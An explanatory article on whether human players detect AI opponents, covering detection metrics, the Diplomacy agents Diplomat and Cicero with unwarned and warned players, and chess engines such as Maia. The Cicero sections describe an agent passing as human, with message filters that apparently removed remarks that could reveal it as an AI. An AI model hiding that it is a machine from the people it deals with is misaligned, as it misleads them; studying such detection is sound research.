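# Whether human players can tell they are competing against an AI agent

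## What counts as detecting an AI opponent, and how it is measured

In games, an AI agent is a program that chooses its own moves, and often writes its own messages, while playing against people. Such agents play chess, shooters, strategy games and board games based on negotiation, and they take part in economists' bargaining experiments. Their human opponents do not always know they are playing against a program. Researchers in computer science, psychology and economics have tried to find out how often people notice and what reveals the agent, and the resulting figures differ widely.

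Much of the difference between studies' results comes from how they define and measure detection rather than from the players. Researchers have counted a player as detecting an AI for typing in the chat that somebody must be a bot, ticking "AI" on a questionnaire after the match, or voting a suspect out of a group. Some studied warned players, who knew before the first move that an opponent might be an AI, and others studied unwarned players, who did not. Scoring methods also vary, and some common ones can give a high score to a player who cannot tell AI opponents from human ones.

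The best-known version of the problem is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Unlike this judge, who can use every question to expose the machine, a game player is also trying to win. The player has to think about the clock, their position and several rivals, and may lose an ally by asking an odd question.

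Being able to question an opponent freely seems to help people detect an AI. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), students read transcripts of Turing tests with early language models. They were right 48.6% of the time, which is about chance, while the original judges, who had asked the questions themselves, were right 64.8% of the time. The two groups came from different populations, so being able to ask questions may not explain the whole gap. A player in a game with chat is somewhere between the two groups, because they can ask questions but have good reasons not to.

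### Three different tasks

Spontaneous suspicion occurs when a player suggests, without being asked, that an opponent is a machine. Researchers look for it in chat logs. *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024) describes a debate game in which a filter flagged every message containing "bot", "AI", "ChatGPT" or "chatbot". In the games that mixed people with agents, something in an agent's language or behaviour prompted 13 of the 21 identifications. The other eight came from players who had arrived suspicious and were looking for a machine. One accusation came from a game with no agents.

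A prompted judgement is a player's answer to the question of whether an opponent was a human or an AI. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, collected 1,572 such judgements from 786 people. The participants worked on a shared task by text chat for ten minutes, in groups of three, without knowing that some teammates could be AI agents. Afterwards, each participant labelled each teammate "Human", "AI" or "Not sure". They were judging teammates, not opponents, but their situation was otherwise that of a player who has no warning about AI and is asked only after the game.

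In a picking-out task, a player knows that a machine is present and has to say which participant it is. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) presents such a game, DoppelBot, for school students. Three to five students chat anonymously with an equal number of AI doubles, each imitating one of the students, and vote in rounds to remove the machines.

When players must pick the AI out of a group, their results need their own baseline, because the success rate of random guessing depends on the group. With one AI among three candidates, a random pick is right a third of the time. In a DoppelBot game with three students and three machine doubles, each student faces two humans and three machines, so a random first vote picks a machine 60% of the time.

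### Why silence is weak evidence

Players who voice no suspicion during a match may have suspected an AI and said nothing, or may never have considered whether their opponent was one. Their silence is therefore not enough to conclude that the agent passed for human.

Psychologists know the first possibility from experiments that deceive their participants. Taylor and Shepperd (1996), in *Probing Suspicion Among Participants in Deception Research*, describe a pilot study in which seven students received false feedback on a practice task. While the experimenter was out of the room, the students compared notes and worked out that the feedback was false. The experimenter later announced that the study had involved deception and asked them three times whether anything had made them suspicious, but none admitted it. They may have wanted to hide that they had talked against instructions, avoid spoiling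 the study, or avoid looking foolish if they were wrong.

Seven students are a small sample, but later studies also suggest that participants don't always report what they notice. *Assessing the Adequacy of Postexperimental Inquiries in Deception Research* (Blackhart, Brown and colleagues, 2012) found that participants were "often unwilling to divulge suspicion", and that a reward or a questionnaire on a computer helped only modestly. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) asked people to choose between two pictures, sometimes presented the rejected picture as the chosen one, and measured their pupils. The pupils widened on the switched trials whether or not the participant mentioned the switch, so some people had evidently noticed it without saying so.

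Players can also become suspicious without changing their moves. *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others* reports an experiment in which participants made money decisions that supposedly affected a stranger, who did not exist. After the debriefing, 84% said they had been entirely unaware of the deception, and 13% said they had been suspicious but uncertain. All those with doubts said they had decided as if the cover story were true. In a competitive game, a player who has spotted the machine may also keep quiet so that the other players do not find out. In the debate game, 13 people identified no agent even though someone else in their game had, which suggests that the information did not always reach the other players.

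The other possibility is that the player never considered the question, which is probably common among unwarned players. Yan and colleagues describe how people in ordinary text chat assume a fluent and responsive partner is human unless something triggers doubt. An agent can therefore go undetected without the player ever having judged whether it was human.

Asking the question only partly fixes this, because the question itself raises the possibility that a machine was present. When Yan and colleagues asked, participants labelled 28% of their human teammates as AIs, but they may not have suspected that many during the chat. According to the Association for Psychological Science, psychologists have used questions about suspicion for decades without verifying experimentally that they work.

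### Hit rates, false alarms and the scores built on them

A verdict on an opponent has four possible outcomes. Calling an AI an AI is a hit, and calling it a human is a miss. Calling a human an AI is a false alarm, and calling a human a human is a correct rejection. The usual measures all come from these four counts:

- Hit rate, also called recall: the share of AI opponents that the player judges to be AIs, or hits / (hits + misses).
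- False-alarm rate: the share of human opponents that the player wrongly judges to be AIs, or false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections).
- Base rate: the share of opponents that really are AIs.
- Accuracy: the share of all verdicts that are right.
- Precision: the share of "AI" verdicts that are right, or hits / (hits + false alarms).
- F-score: the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

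A hit rate shows whether players can detect AIs only when it is compared with the false-alarm rate. In a study by Yan and colleagues, participants correctly labelled 217 of 685 AI teammates as AIs, a hit rate of 31.7%. They also labelled 245 of 887 human teammates as AIs, a false-alarm rate of 27.6%, and chance could account for the difference. Both rates count "Not sure" answers as failures to say "AI". Excluding those answers raises the rates to about 38% and 33%, and the gap stays almost as small. Humans may also try to be mistaken for AIs, as some players of the online guessing game *Human or Not?* (2023) did by impersonating bots.

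Accuracy and the F-score have a different weakness. In an invented example, two players each judge 100 opponents. One calls every opponent an AI without looking. The other looks closely, correctly identifies three quarters of the AIs, and mistakes one human in ten for an AI.

| Player | AIs among the 100 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
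| Calls everyone an AI | 80 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 0.89 |
| Looks closely | 80 | 75% | 10% | 78% | 97% | 0.85 |
| Calls everyone an AI | 20 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Looks closely | 20 | 75% | 10% | 87% | 65% | 0.70 |

A player who always answers "AI" has an accuracy of b and an F-score of 2b / (1 + b), where b is the base rate, the proportion of opponents that are AIs. This player therefore scores well on both measures when most opponents are AIs, and poorly when most are human. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a judge without any information maximises the expected F-score by answering "positive" (here, "AI") every time, whatever the base rate. If half the opponents are AIs, this strategy yields an F-score of 0.67. The F-score also excludes correct rejections, so a player gets no direct credit for recognising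 a human.

Experimenters often give most of the seats to AI agents, as Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) did with Cicero in the board game Diplomacy in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. A player in such a game can get a high F-score by labeling every opponent an AI. If b is the share of opponents that are AI, this strategy scores 2b / (1 + b), so a player's F-score should be compared with that value rather than with zero.

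### Sensitivity

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with telling a signal from noise, offers a measure that does not depend on the base rate. It is called sensitivity and written d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. To see what the difference measures, suppose that every opponent seems more or less machine-like to the player. This impression varies among both humans and AIs, but AIs seem more machine-like on average. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains for detection in general. At d′ = 0, the player cannot tell AIs from humans.

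The player also needs a threshold above which an impression counts as "AI". Researchers call this threshold the criterion, c, and compute it as −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], so a negative value indicates a tendency to say "AI". Lowering the threshold raises both hits and false alarms but does not change d′. The close observer in the table has a d′ of about 1.96 at either base rate. The player who calls everyone an AI has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and therefore no sensitivity. In the study by Yan and colleagues, participants had a d′ of 0.117, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

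Measuring d′ separately from the criterion guards against the common error of mistaking a greater tendency to answer "AI" for better detection. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) evaluates a course on spotting AI-generated images. The course used 50 AI images and only seven real ones, so it could have taught trainees just to answer "AI" more often. But d′ rose by 0.36, while the criterion moved by a statistically insignificant 0.12, so the analysts do seem to have become better at telling AI images from real ones.

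Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers commonly add half a count to the hits and to the false alarms, and one to each total. Both Yan and colleagues and *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) apply this correction. It has little effect in large samples. But if the player in the table who calls everyone an AI faces 80 machines and 20 humans, the correction gives a d′ of about 0.5, even though the player does not distinguish between them, because it shifts the rate for the smaller group more. Values of d′ for single players with few opponents therefore call for some caution.

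Researchers can also use sensitivity to compare the tasks. *Represented but misread* (2026) computes d′ from the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms as the threshold moves. That area equals the chance of correctly picking the AI from a pair of one human and one AI. A player with a d′ of 1 would pick correctly about 76% of the time. The same player would be right about 69% of the time when judging opponents one at a time, if half were AIs and the player used the best threshold.

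d′ does not show whether a player fails because the machine leaves no clues or because the player does not use them. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail* by showing more than 3,800 human judges pairs of short written answers, one by a person and one by an OpenAI model. d′ fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with the later GPT-5 when judges were asked to find the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they were asked to find the human's, so the wording of the question also mattered. Yet a simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation still identified the source of the GPT-5 pairs with 92.5% accuracy, which suggests that the clues had become only slightly weaker and that people were missing most of them.

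The same was true in live group chats, where a model given the dialogue identified the AI teammate in 95.3% of groups with two humans and one AI, compared with 33.3% by chance. An agent that players fail to notice therefore does not necessarily behave like a human.

### What a warning does to the same clue

How strongly a player should suspect an AI after seeing a clue depends on what the player believed beforehand. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the opponent is an AI after the clue equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely an AI is than a human to produce the clue.

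Two players can interpret the same evidence equally well and still reach different conclusions, because they start with different beliefs about how common AI opponents are. Suppose an opponent sends an odd message that an AI is three times as likely to send as a human. A player who thinks that 1% of opponents are AIs starts with odds of 1 to 99. The message raises them to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%, so the player should still think the opponent is very probably human. A player who thinks that half of opponents are AIs starts at 1 to 1, moves to 3 to 1, and should now be 75% sure that the opponent is an AI.

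To go from the 1% starting point to 75% on a single clue, the first player would need one that is 297 times as likely to come from an AI as from a human. Few remarks in a game chat are such strong evidence. Several weaker clues could add up, but it would take five odd messages of the original kind, each independent of the others, to push the probability past one half. A warning that raises the starting probability can therefore matter more than skill at noticing clues.

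The effect on the scores is just as large. Suppose 30% of AIs and 10% of humans send an odd message during a game, and a player accuses an opponent only when the probability that it is an AI exceeds one half. The player who started at 1% accuses nobody and has a hit rate of zero. The player who started at 50% accuses everyone who sends an odd message and has a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The warning has produced all of the hits and false alarms without improving perception.

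Real warnings may do more than this. A warned player can set traps and ask test questions, so a warning could raise sensitivity as well as lower the threshold for an accusation. Either effect could produce a higher hit rate. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to ask warned and unwarned players the same question and include enough human opponents to measure false alarms.

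## Diplomacy with and without a warning that an AI is playing

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe on the eve of the First World War. Each player runs one of Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres that players capture by moving armies and fleets into them. A player with 18 supply centres wins outright. Most games end earlier, because the remaining players agree to a draw or the game reaches a set date. The score then depends on how many centres each player holds.

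Each turn starts with players negotiating in private, two at a time, about anything they like. All players then submit their orders at the same time, one per unit. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's, and a fleet can carry an army across the sea. The side with more support wins a contested region, and equal sides block each other, so players can rarely advance without help. Promises aren't binding, so an ally who agreed to support an attack may order an invasion instead.

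A Diplomacy player may exchange dozens of messages with an opponent, and after every turn can compare what the opponent promised with what the opponent did. The player therefore has many chances to notice if an AI agent's language or conduct gives it away. Two negotiating agents, Diplomat and Cicero, have played against people in published tests, and Cicero has faced both players who were warned that an AI was playing and players who were not.

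### Diplomat and its formal language

Computer scientists at the Hebrew University had a negotiating program playing against people by the late 1980s. Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann describe the program, Diplomat, in *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations* (1989). It took three programmers three years to write. Its modules were named after government departments, such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defense (Kraus and Lehmann, *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent*, 1995). It also had "personality" settings for aggressiveness, loyalty and willingness to take chances, which could change during a game.

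Players, including Diplomat, negotiated in a formal language rather than free English. The language had four kinds of message (declarations, questions, suggestions and answers), built from simple sentences about the game. One sample message proposes a cooperation agreement between England and France against Germany. When Diplomat received a detailed suggestion, it filled in any missing details, searched for a set of orders that fitted the suggestion, and compared the expected profit with that of other plans. It could evaluate more than 70% of the suggestions it received, and it asked for more details about the rest.

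Kraus and colleagues tried Diplomat out over 100 seasons of play and concluded that it was difficult to distinguish from a human player. Their brief evidence is that many players in the games they held did not guess which power Diplomat was playing. Danny Loeb, who was working on a rival program, agreed that it "negotiates like a human", but this was his impression as an expert, and he gave no count of players' guesses.

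The claim that many players did not guess correctly is hard to interpret, because Kraus and colleagues do not report how many people played, how many guessed correctly, or what the players knew beforehand. They liked Diplomacy partly because an agent could take a seat without the humans knowing, which suggests that the players were not warned. But players trying to guess which power the program was playing must already have known that there was a program. A random guess among six opponents is right 17% of the time. Even if half of the players had guessed correctly, three times the rate expected by chance, it would still be true that many did not. The number of games was also small. A game year has two seasons of movement, so 100 seasons would fill only about six games of eight years each.

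The formal language makes the result even harder to apply to ordinary conversation. It removes many of the cues people might use to judge a text, such as spelling, humour, tone and small talk, so a human's messages look as mechanical as the program's. Players also cannot ask an opponent a personal question or set a verbal trap, because the language covers only the game. They can judge only by the content of the proposals, the timing, and whether the sender keeps agreements. To go unnoticed, Diplomat had to negotiate plausibly but did not have to write like a person.

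### How Cicero produced its messages

Cicero had to write like a person. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, who worked mainly at Meta, introduced it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the full game, which includes negotiating in ordinary English. They took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and trained it further on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy, where people play online.

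A model that only imitates such messages will sound like a Diplomacy player, but its messages will not serve any plan. Cicero therefore planned before it wrote. It predicted what each player was likely to do from the board and the conversations so far, and chose its own orders in response. It then gave its language model an "intent", which consisted of the orders Cicero planned for itself and orders for the message's recipient that were both likely and useful to Cicero. The language model wrote a message to match. Cicero replanned whenever it sent or received a message, and played its latest plan at the end of the turn.

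Its moves also had to make sense to people. Agents that learn only by playing against copies of themselves can become strong while developing habits that human allies do not understand. To avoid this, Bakhtin and colleagues used a planning method called piKL, which assumes that each player i looks for the strategy πᵢ that maximises

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the expected value of the strategy given the other players' strategies π₋ᵢ, and τᵢ is a strategy that imitates how humans play in the same situation. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two strategies differ. λ sets the penalty for departing from human play, so the predicted play stays close to what people usually do when λ is large and follows expected value when it is small. Cicero used a smaller λ for its own orders than for its predictions of others, so it could make an unusual move when it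 expected to gain enough.

Before sending a message, Cicero ran it through several filters. Sixteen classifiers checked for nonsense, and in a test on 362 messages labelled by experts, they caught 83% of the nonsensical ones. Other filters rejected messages that contradicted Cicero's plan, gave away too much to an enemy, repeated an earlier message or contained insults. The team also blocked about a hundred words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", because the model tended to invent details about a personal life and previous games. The filters were meant to improve the messages, but they will also have removed remarks that could have exposed Cicero as an AI.

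Cicero's messages still had many flaws. Experts rated unfiltered messages that the model had written for 126 game situations. They found 87% consistent with the state of the board, 93% consistent with the plan, and 37% of notably high quality. In one test game against a member of the team, Cicero asked for a move to Venice and later objected to it, and its opponent had to point out that Cicero had suggested it.

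### Forty games with unwarned players

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. These were "blitz" games, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and lasted two hours at most. Players could not see each other's usernames during a game. Cicero held one seat in each game and met 82 different people, who each faced it about three times on average. It sent about 130 messages per game, according to Meta's *AI GAMEPLAY* page.

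Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%. Cicero came second among the 19 participants who had played at least five games. Some humans in the league had results as good or better, so its strength alone would not have shown that it was an AI.

Bakhtin and colleagues report that no message during the games indicated that a player believed an AI was taking part. One player said in chat after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but other players in the league did not identify the agent. One player in 82, or about 1%, therefore voiced suspicion without being prompted.

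Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Cicero "passed as a human player", but these observations show only that almost nobody voiced a suspicion where the researchers could find it. The previous section explained why players who suspect something may keep quiet, and Diplomacy adds another reason, because all negotiation is private. A player who suspected Austria of being a bot would have had little to gain by telling Austria, and more reason to tell Italy or Turkey in a conversation that Cicero could not see. The researchers do not say whether they checked the messages between human players. Usernames were also hidden, so someone who noticed odd behaviour in one game could not look out for the same opponent in the next.

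The original study seems not to have asked its 82 players whether any of their opponents had been a computer, so there seems to be no hit rate or false-alarm rate for them. In a later paper, Wongkamjan and colleagues write that the study did ask players this "ex post facto", but the original does not support their claim. Its account of the league mentions only the absence of in-game remarks and the one comment after play, and its description of how the team informed players afterwards mentions no such question.

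Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped keep Cicero's mistakes from raising more suspicion, and that it also helped that people occasionally make similar mistakes. Both suggestions are plausible. A player with five minutes to negotiate with up to six opponents has little time to reread a conversation, and someone who contradicts an earlier message may have mixed up two allies. The team expected slower games, where players discuss their plans in more detail, to be a harder test. But they did not compare fast games with slow ones or ask players how they had made sense of the mistakes, so these ideas remain guesses.

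### What the league players knew

The webDiplomacy site told its users, including the league's players, that it had taken part in AI research and that certain game modes let them play against AI agents. Nobody told the league's players that an agent was in their own game, so they count as unwarned here. The notice could even have reassured some of them, if they took it to mean that AI agents appeared only in those modes.

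The team said they did not tell players more because they wanted to find out whether Cicero could pass as human in a blind test, and because they expected disclosing the agent's identity to hinder a fair evaluation. Success in Diplomacy depends on cooperation, and people treat artificial conversation partners differently from human ones. The team expected warned players to try to identify the agent and then favour it or refuse to work with it. They had seen signs of this in earlier experiments with a version of Diplomacy without messages, where several players said they tried to find the agent in order to attack it, though they often could not identify it.

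The team waited until the league was over to tell all participants that they had played with an AI agent. It then asked players for consent to publish their conversations with Cicero and gave everyone a way to contact the researchers.

### Twenty-four games with warned players

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games and told the players beforehand that a computer was playing, which the league had withheld from its players. Each game had two to four humans, and Cicero filled the remaining seats. Across all the games, humans held 69 seats and Cicero held 99.

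The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums, including groups on Discord and Reddit, and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Games typically lasted fourteen movement turns, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn. Besides playing, the players guessed whether each opposing power was a human or an AI, and the paper reports the accuracy of these guesses turn by turn. They marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. They also entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation.

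The players' average F-score for identifying Cicero was 0.58 after the first movement turn and rose throughout the game to 0.81 at the end. Players meeting Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and returning players did better. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that players "can reliably (but not perfectly) identify the bot", and that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such agents exist.

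The paper does not define these seemingly high scores. It does not state whether "AI" or "human" counts as the positive answer, or whether the average runs over players, games or individual guesses. Its graph caption refers to "correctly identifying other players as Cicero", which suggests that "AI" is the positive answer. If so, the scores have to be compared with the score a player would get by calling everyone an AI.

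That baseline depends on how many of the players' opponents were Cicero. Every human player had six opponents. The 24 games had 69 human seats in total, with two to four humans in each game, so between 63% and 68% of the opponents that humans faced were Cicero. Always answering "AI" would therefore give an F-score of 0.78 to 0.81 if all guesses are pooled, or 0.76 to 0.81 if scores are averaged across players. The final result of 0.81 is at the top of the range that players could have reached without telling humans and Cicero apart, and the first-timers' 0.77 is near the bottom.

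The players' F-score of 0.58 after the first turn is what random guessing would produce. A player who flips a coin for each opponent gets an F-score of b / (b + ½), where b is the share of opponents that are AIs. In these games, that comes to between 0.56 and 0.58.

The final score provides little information, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose three humans are playing, so each faces four Ciceros and two other humans.

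| Player | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | F-score if "AI" is positive | F-score if "human" is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Calls everyone an AI | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Tells them apart fairly well | 75% | 20% | 77% | 0.81 | 0.70 |

When "AI" is the positive answer, a player who can tell humans from Cicero fairly well scores almost the same as one who labels every opponent an AI. The rise from 0.58 to 0.81 could therefore mean that players learned to recognise Cicero over the course of the game, or that they started by guessing and gradually realised that most of their opponents were machines.

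If "human" was the positive answer, however, calling everyone human would score only 0.50 in this example, so 0.81 would be evidence of real skill. The same would be true if the researchers had averaged the scores for the two answers. The claim of reliable identification may be correct, but the published F-scores cannot confirm it. The paper does not report the number of humans whom players mistook for Cicero, which would settle the question.

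The same doubt applies to returning players' better scores. These players may have learned Cicero's habits. They may also have learned that it usually held four or five of the seven seats, which would improve their scores even if they could not tell which opponents were Cicero.

Players were not very confident that they could identify the AIs. In a survey, they rated the statement "I am able to identify all AIs" on a five-point scale. Of 42 responses, 29% agreed, 33% disagreed and 38% were neutral. Identifying every AI is a demanding standard, so players who did not agree may still have been able to identify some.

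### Winning most of the games from most of the seats

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance of winning. Wongkamjan and colleagues take the 20 wins as a strong indication of superhuman strategy.

Luck does not easily explain Cicero's 20 wins, since with equal chances for every seat it would win 20 or more games in only about 1% of such series. Cicero won from 20% of its seats and humans from 6% of theirs, so it was a considerably better player than the people it met. But 24 fast games against forum recruits cannot show how it would do against the best players, so they do not establish that it was superhuman. People also played some powers more often than others. They played France, an easy power, 14 times and England only five times.

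Cicero's messages contributed little to this success. In 180 further games, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other, with some able to send normal messages, some able to send only information about moves, and some sending random messages from old games. The type of message made no statistically significant difference to the number of supply centres, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. An agent that wins through its moves can keep winning after its opponents have seen through its messages.

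Cicero's strength may have helped people identify it. As Austria, humans finished with an average of one supply centre and Cicero with 7.9. Even without reading the messages closely, a player late in the game could have guessed that the large powers were machines and the struggling ones were people. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report what players based their guesses on, so it is impossible to separate the effect of this clue from that of the conversation.

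### How warned players treated Cicero

The players' behaviour towards Cicero provides evidence that does not depend on the F-score. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other humans. The paper divides both numbers by all 7,395 messages that humans sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6% and makes the difference look sixfold. However, humans sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other (about 5,151 and 2,276), because it held most of the seats. Lies made up 5.3% of the messages to Cicero and 2.0% of those to other humans.

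Players therefore lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often as they lied to people. The two rates would probably be closer if players had no idea who was who. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied strategically because they believed Cicero does not hold grudges, which would require them to have identified Cicero at least some of the time. But they may also have lied to it because it was winning, and people have good reasons to deceive a strong rival whether or not it is a machine. A few players who lied a great deal could also account for much of the gap. Counting lies by what each player believed about the recipient would help separate these explanations, but the paper counts them only by the recipient's true identity.

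The players' orders do not show the same pattern. The researchers built a program that extracts promises from messages and compares them with the orders that follow. By this measure, humans treated Cicero no worse than they treated each other, breaking a commitment in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to other humans. However, only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were genuine, and it misses false promises of friendship or alliance because it looks at specific moves.

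Players also distrusted Cicero more than they distrusted each other. They believed that 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from humans. Yet the program detected broken commitments to humans in only 0.76% of Cicero's messages, half the rate between humans. Players were not good at recognising lies, correctly identifying only five in the 2,276 messages they received from other people.

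Cicero was also less persuasive. The researchers counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient ordered the suggested move and had not planned it before the negotiation. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and Cicero in 10.9% of its attempts. In the survey, 52% of respondents disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, while 31% disagreed that they had been able to do so with other players.

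Players may have trusted Cicero less because they recognised it as a machine. Alternatively, its messages may have seemed dishonest because they contained errors and contradictions, which players could notice without drawing any conclusion about who had written them. In either case, people responded differently to Cicero's messages or moves than to those of a human player. Its play was therefore probably distinguishable from a person's, although the F-scores do not show how often players correctly attributed the difference to an AI.

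### Why the two results cannot be compared directly

Comparing one suspicious player in 82 with an F-score of 0.81 does not show the effect of the warning, because the two numbers measure different things and the games differed in many other ways.

| | Bakhtin and colleagues | Wongkamjan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information before play | General notice on the website about AI research | Statement that a computer was playing in the game |
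| Evidence of detection | Remarks that players made of their own accord | A guess about every opponent |
| Cicero's share of the seats | One in seven | 59% on average |
| Negotiation per turn | Five minutes | Ten minutes |
| Human players | Members of an online blitz league | Paid recruits from Diplomacy forums |
| Additional tasks | None reported | Marking every message for lies and entering planned moves |
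| Public knowledge of Cicero | None until after the games | Widely reported in the press |

Nearly all of these differences would tend to produce more "AI" verdicts in the later study. Players who have to decide whether each message is a lie must read it closely. Longer turns also leave room for more messages. Cicero sent about 205 per seat in the later study, compared with about 130 per game in the league. Humans in the later study sent about 107 per seat, so the volume of Cicero's messages could have been a clue. A player who faces four or five copies of the same agent can notice that several opponents write alike, which was impossible in the league. Some players had also met Cicero before and knew what to look for.

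The warning probably did matter, because it raises a player's initial estimate of the chance that an opponent is an AI. An odd message that an AI is three times as likely to send as a human should hardly worry a league player who thinks AI opponents are rare. For a player who knows that at least one of six opponents is a computer, the chance starts at 17% or more, and the same message raises it to at least 38%. For someone who has realised that two thirds of the opponents are machines, it rises from 67% to 86%. The contradictions that league players put down to haste could have been enough to identify Cicero as an AI in the later games, even if players were no better at telling humans from machines.

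Researchers could measure the effect of the warning alone by entering one agent per game in a league and warning a random half of the players. Neither study did this, so the size of the effect in Diplomacy is unknown.

Both studies also used the same agent, whose language model dates from 2022 and is small by current standards. No comparable series of human Diplomacy games against a newer language model seems to have appeared since 2025. Newer models write more fluently, and in the ten-minute group chats that Yan and colleagues studied in 2026, unwarned participants could hardly tell AI teammates from human ones. Diplomacy is a longer test. An agent has to stay consistent in what it tells six people over two or three hours, and after every turn each of them can check its orders against its promises.

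## Telling a machine by its moves in chess, shooters and strategy games

People who played against Cicero in Diplomacy could search its messages for signs of a machine. Most games have no such messages, so players can only judge an opponent by how it plays. A chess player sees the opponent's moves and the time each one takes, and a player in a shooter sees another character run, aim and fire.

### What play can reveal

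Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, asked 24 chess players how they would try to tell a chess engine (a chess-playing program) from a person. The players expected engines to find very precise tactics, sacrifice pieces unnecessarily and make odd-looking mistakes. They also thought an engine would move quickly in complicated positions, where people stop to think.

Strength is the most obvious of these clues. Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time of the experiment, has an estimated rating above 3600 on the Elo scale of playing strength, and no human has ever exceeded 2882. But thousands of people can also beat a club player, and losing to a grandmaster may feel much the same as losing to Stockfish.

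Players can recognize an engine of any strength by its timing if it answers hard and easy positions equally fast, though a programmer can hide this by adding a delay. They also notice whether an opponent plays at a consistent level, since a brilliant combination followed by a senseless retreat suggests a deliberately weakened program.

In games with more freedom than chess, players look for a purpose behind the opponent's actions. *Behavioral Cues of Humanness in Complex Environments* (2020), an experiment with a survival game, quotes a participant who noticed that the other player did not collect the logs after the trees came down.

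### Playing well and playing like a person

An agent can play well without playing like a person. The chess engine Stockfish looks for the best move. To make it beatable, its developers added a setting that makes it sometimes play a move it has ranked lower, but the resulting errors often don't resemble human ones. A person may lose a piece by missing a threat that many other people would also miss, whereas the weakened engine mixes superhuman moves with blunders that no human line of thought would explain.

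Maia, another chess engine, is trained to predict the move a person would make. It has nine versions for different skill levels, each trained on 12 million games between people on the website Lichess. Unlike Stockfish, Maia does not search through possible continuations before it moves. If a person blundered in a training game, the blunder is the correct prediction, so Maia learns people's typical mistakes along with their typical good moves.

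Training an engine on human games therefore changes the kind of errors it makes, whereas adjusting its strength setting does not. The Dutch experiment by Eisma and colleagues tested whether players notice the difference.

### Twenty-four chess players and four opponents

Each player in the experiment played eight games, with five minutes a side, and met each of four opponents twice. The opponents were a human, a version of Maia trained on games by players rated around 1100, Stockfish at level 4 of 20, and Stockfish at full strength. The players knew that any opponent could be a human or an engine, and the experimenters told them that their main job was to recognise the opponent rather than win. They thought aloud as they played and gave a verdict after each game.

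Koerts's master's thesis about the same experiment, *Assessing perceived Humanness of Artificial Intelligence in Chess* (2024), explains how the design removed some easy clues. Strong engines sometimes find the best move in less than a second, so the experimenter entered every move after about ten seconds, whether a person or an engine had chosen it. The games also began from balanced positions nine moves in, because strong engines reproduce well-known openings exactly and weak ones play openings that no decent human player would try.

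The table shows how often the players called each opponent an engine. The d′ values are calculated from the pooled counts with the usual half-count correction, and the false-alarm rate comes from the games against the human.

| Opponent | Strength | Called an engine, of 48 games | Correct verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Rated 1136 | 14 | 71% | – |
| Maia | Around 1100 | 15 | 31% | 0.06 |
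| Weakened Stockfish | Slightly above the players | 30 | 63% | 0.85 |
| Full-strength Stockfish | Superhuman | 36 | 75% | 1.19 |

Players were right in 115 of the 192 games, or 60%. Answering "engine" every time would have been right in 75%, because three of the four opponents were engines, but players did not know that proportion. The rates for each opponent are more informative, and show that players could distinguish both versions of Stockfish from the human to some extent, but Maia hardly at all.

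The result for Maia is the most convincing, because Maia and the human opponent played at about the same level. The players, whose average rating was 1564, mostly beat both. With strength and timing equal, they could judge only by the style of the moves, which did not help them identify the machine.

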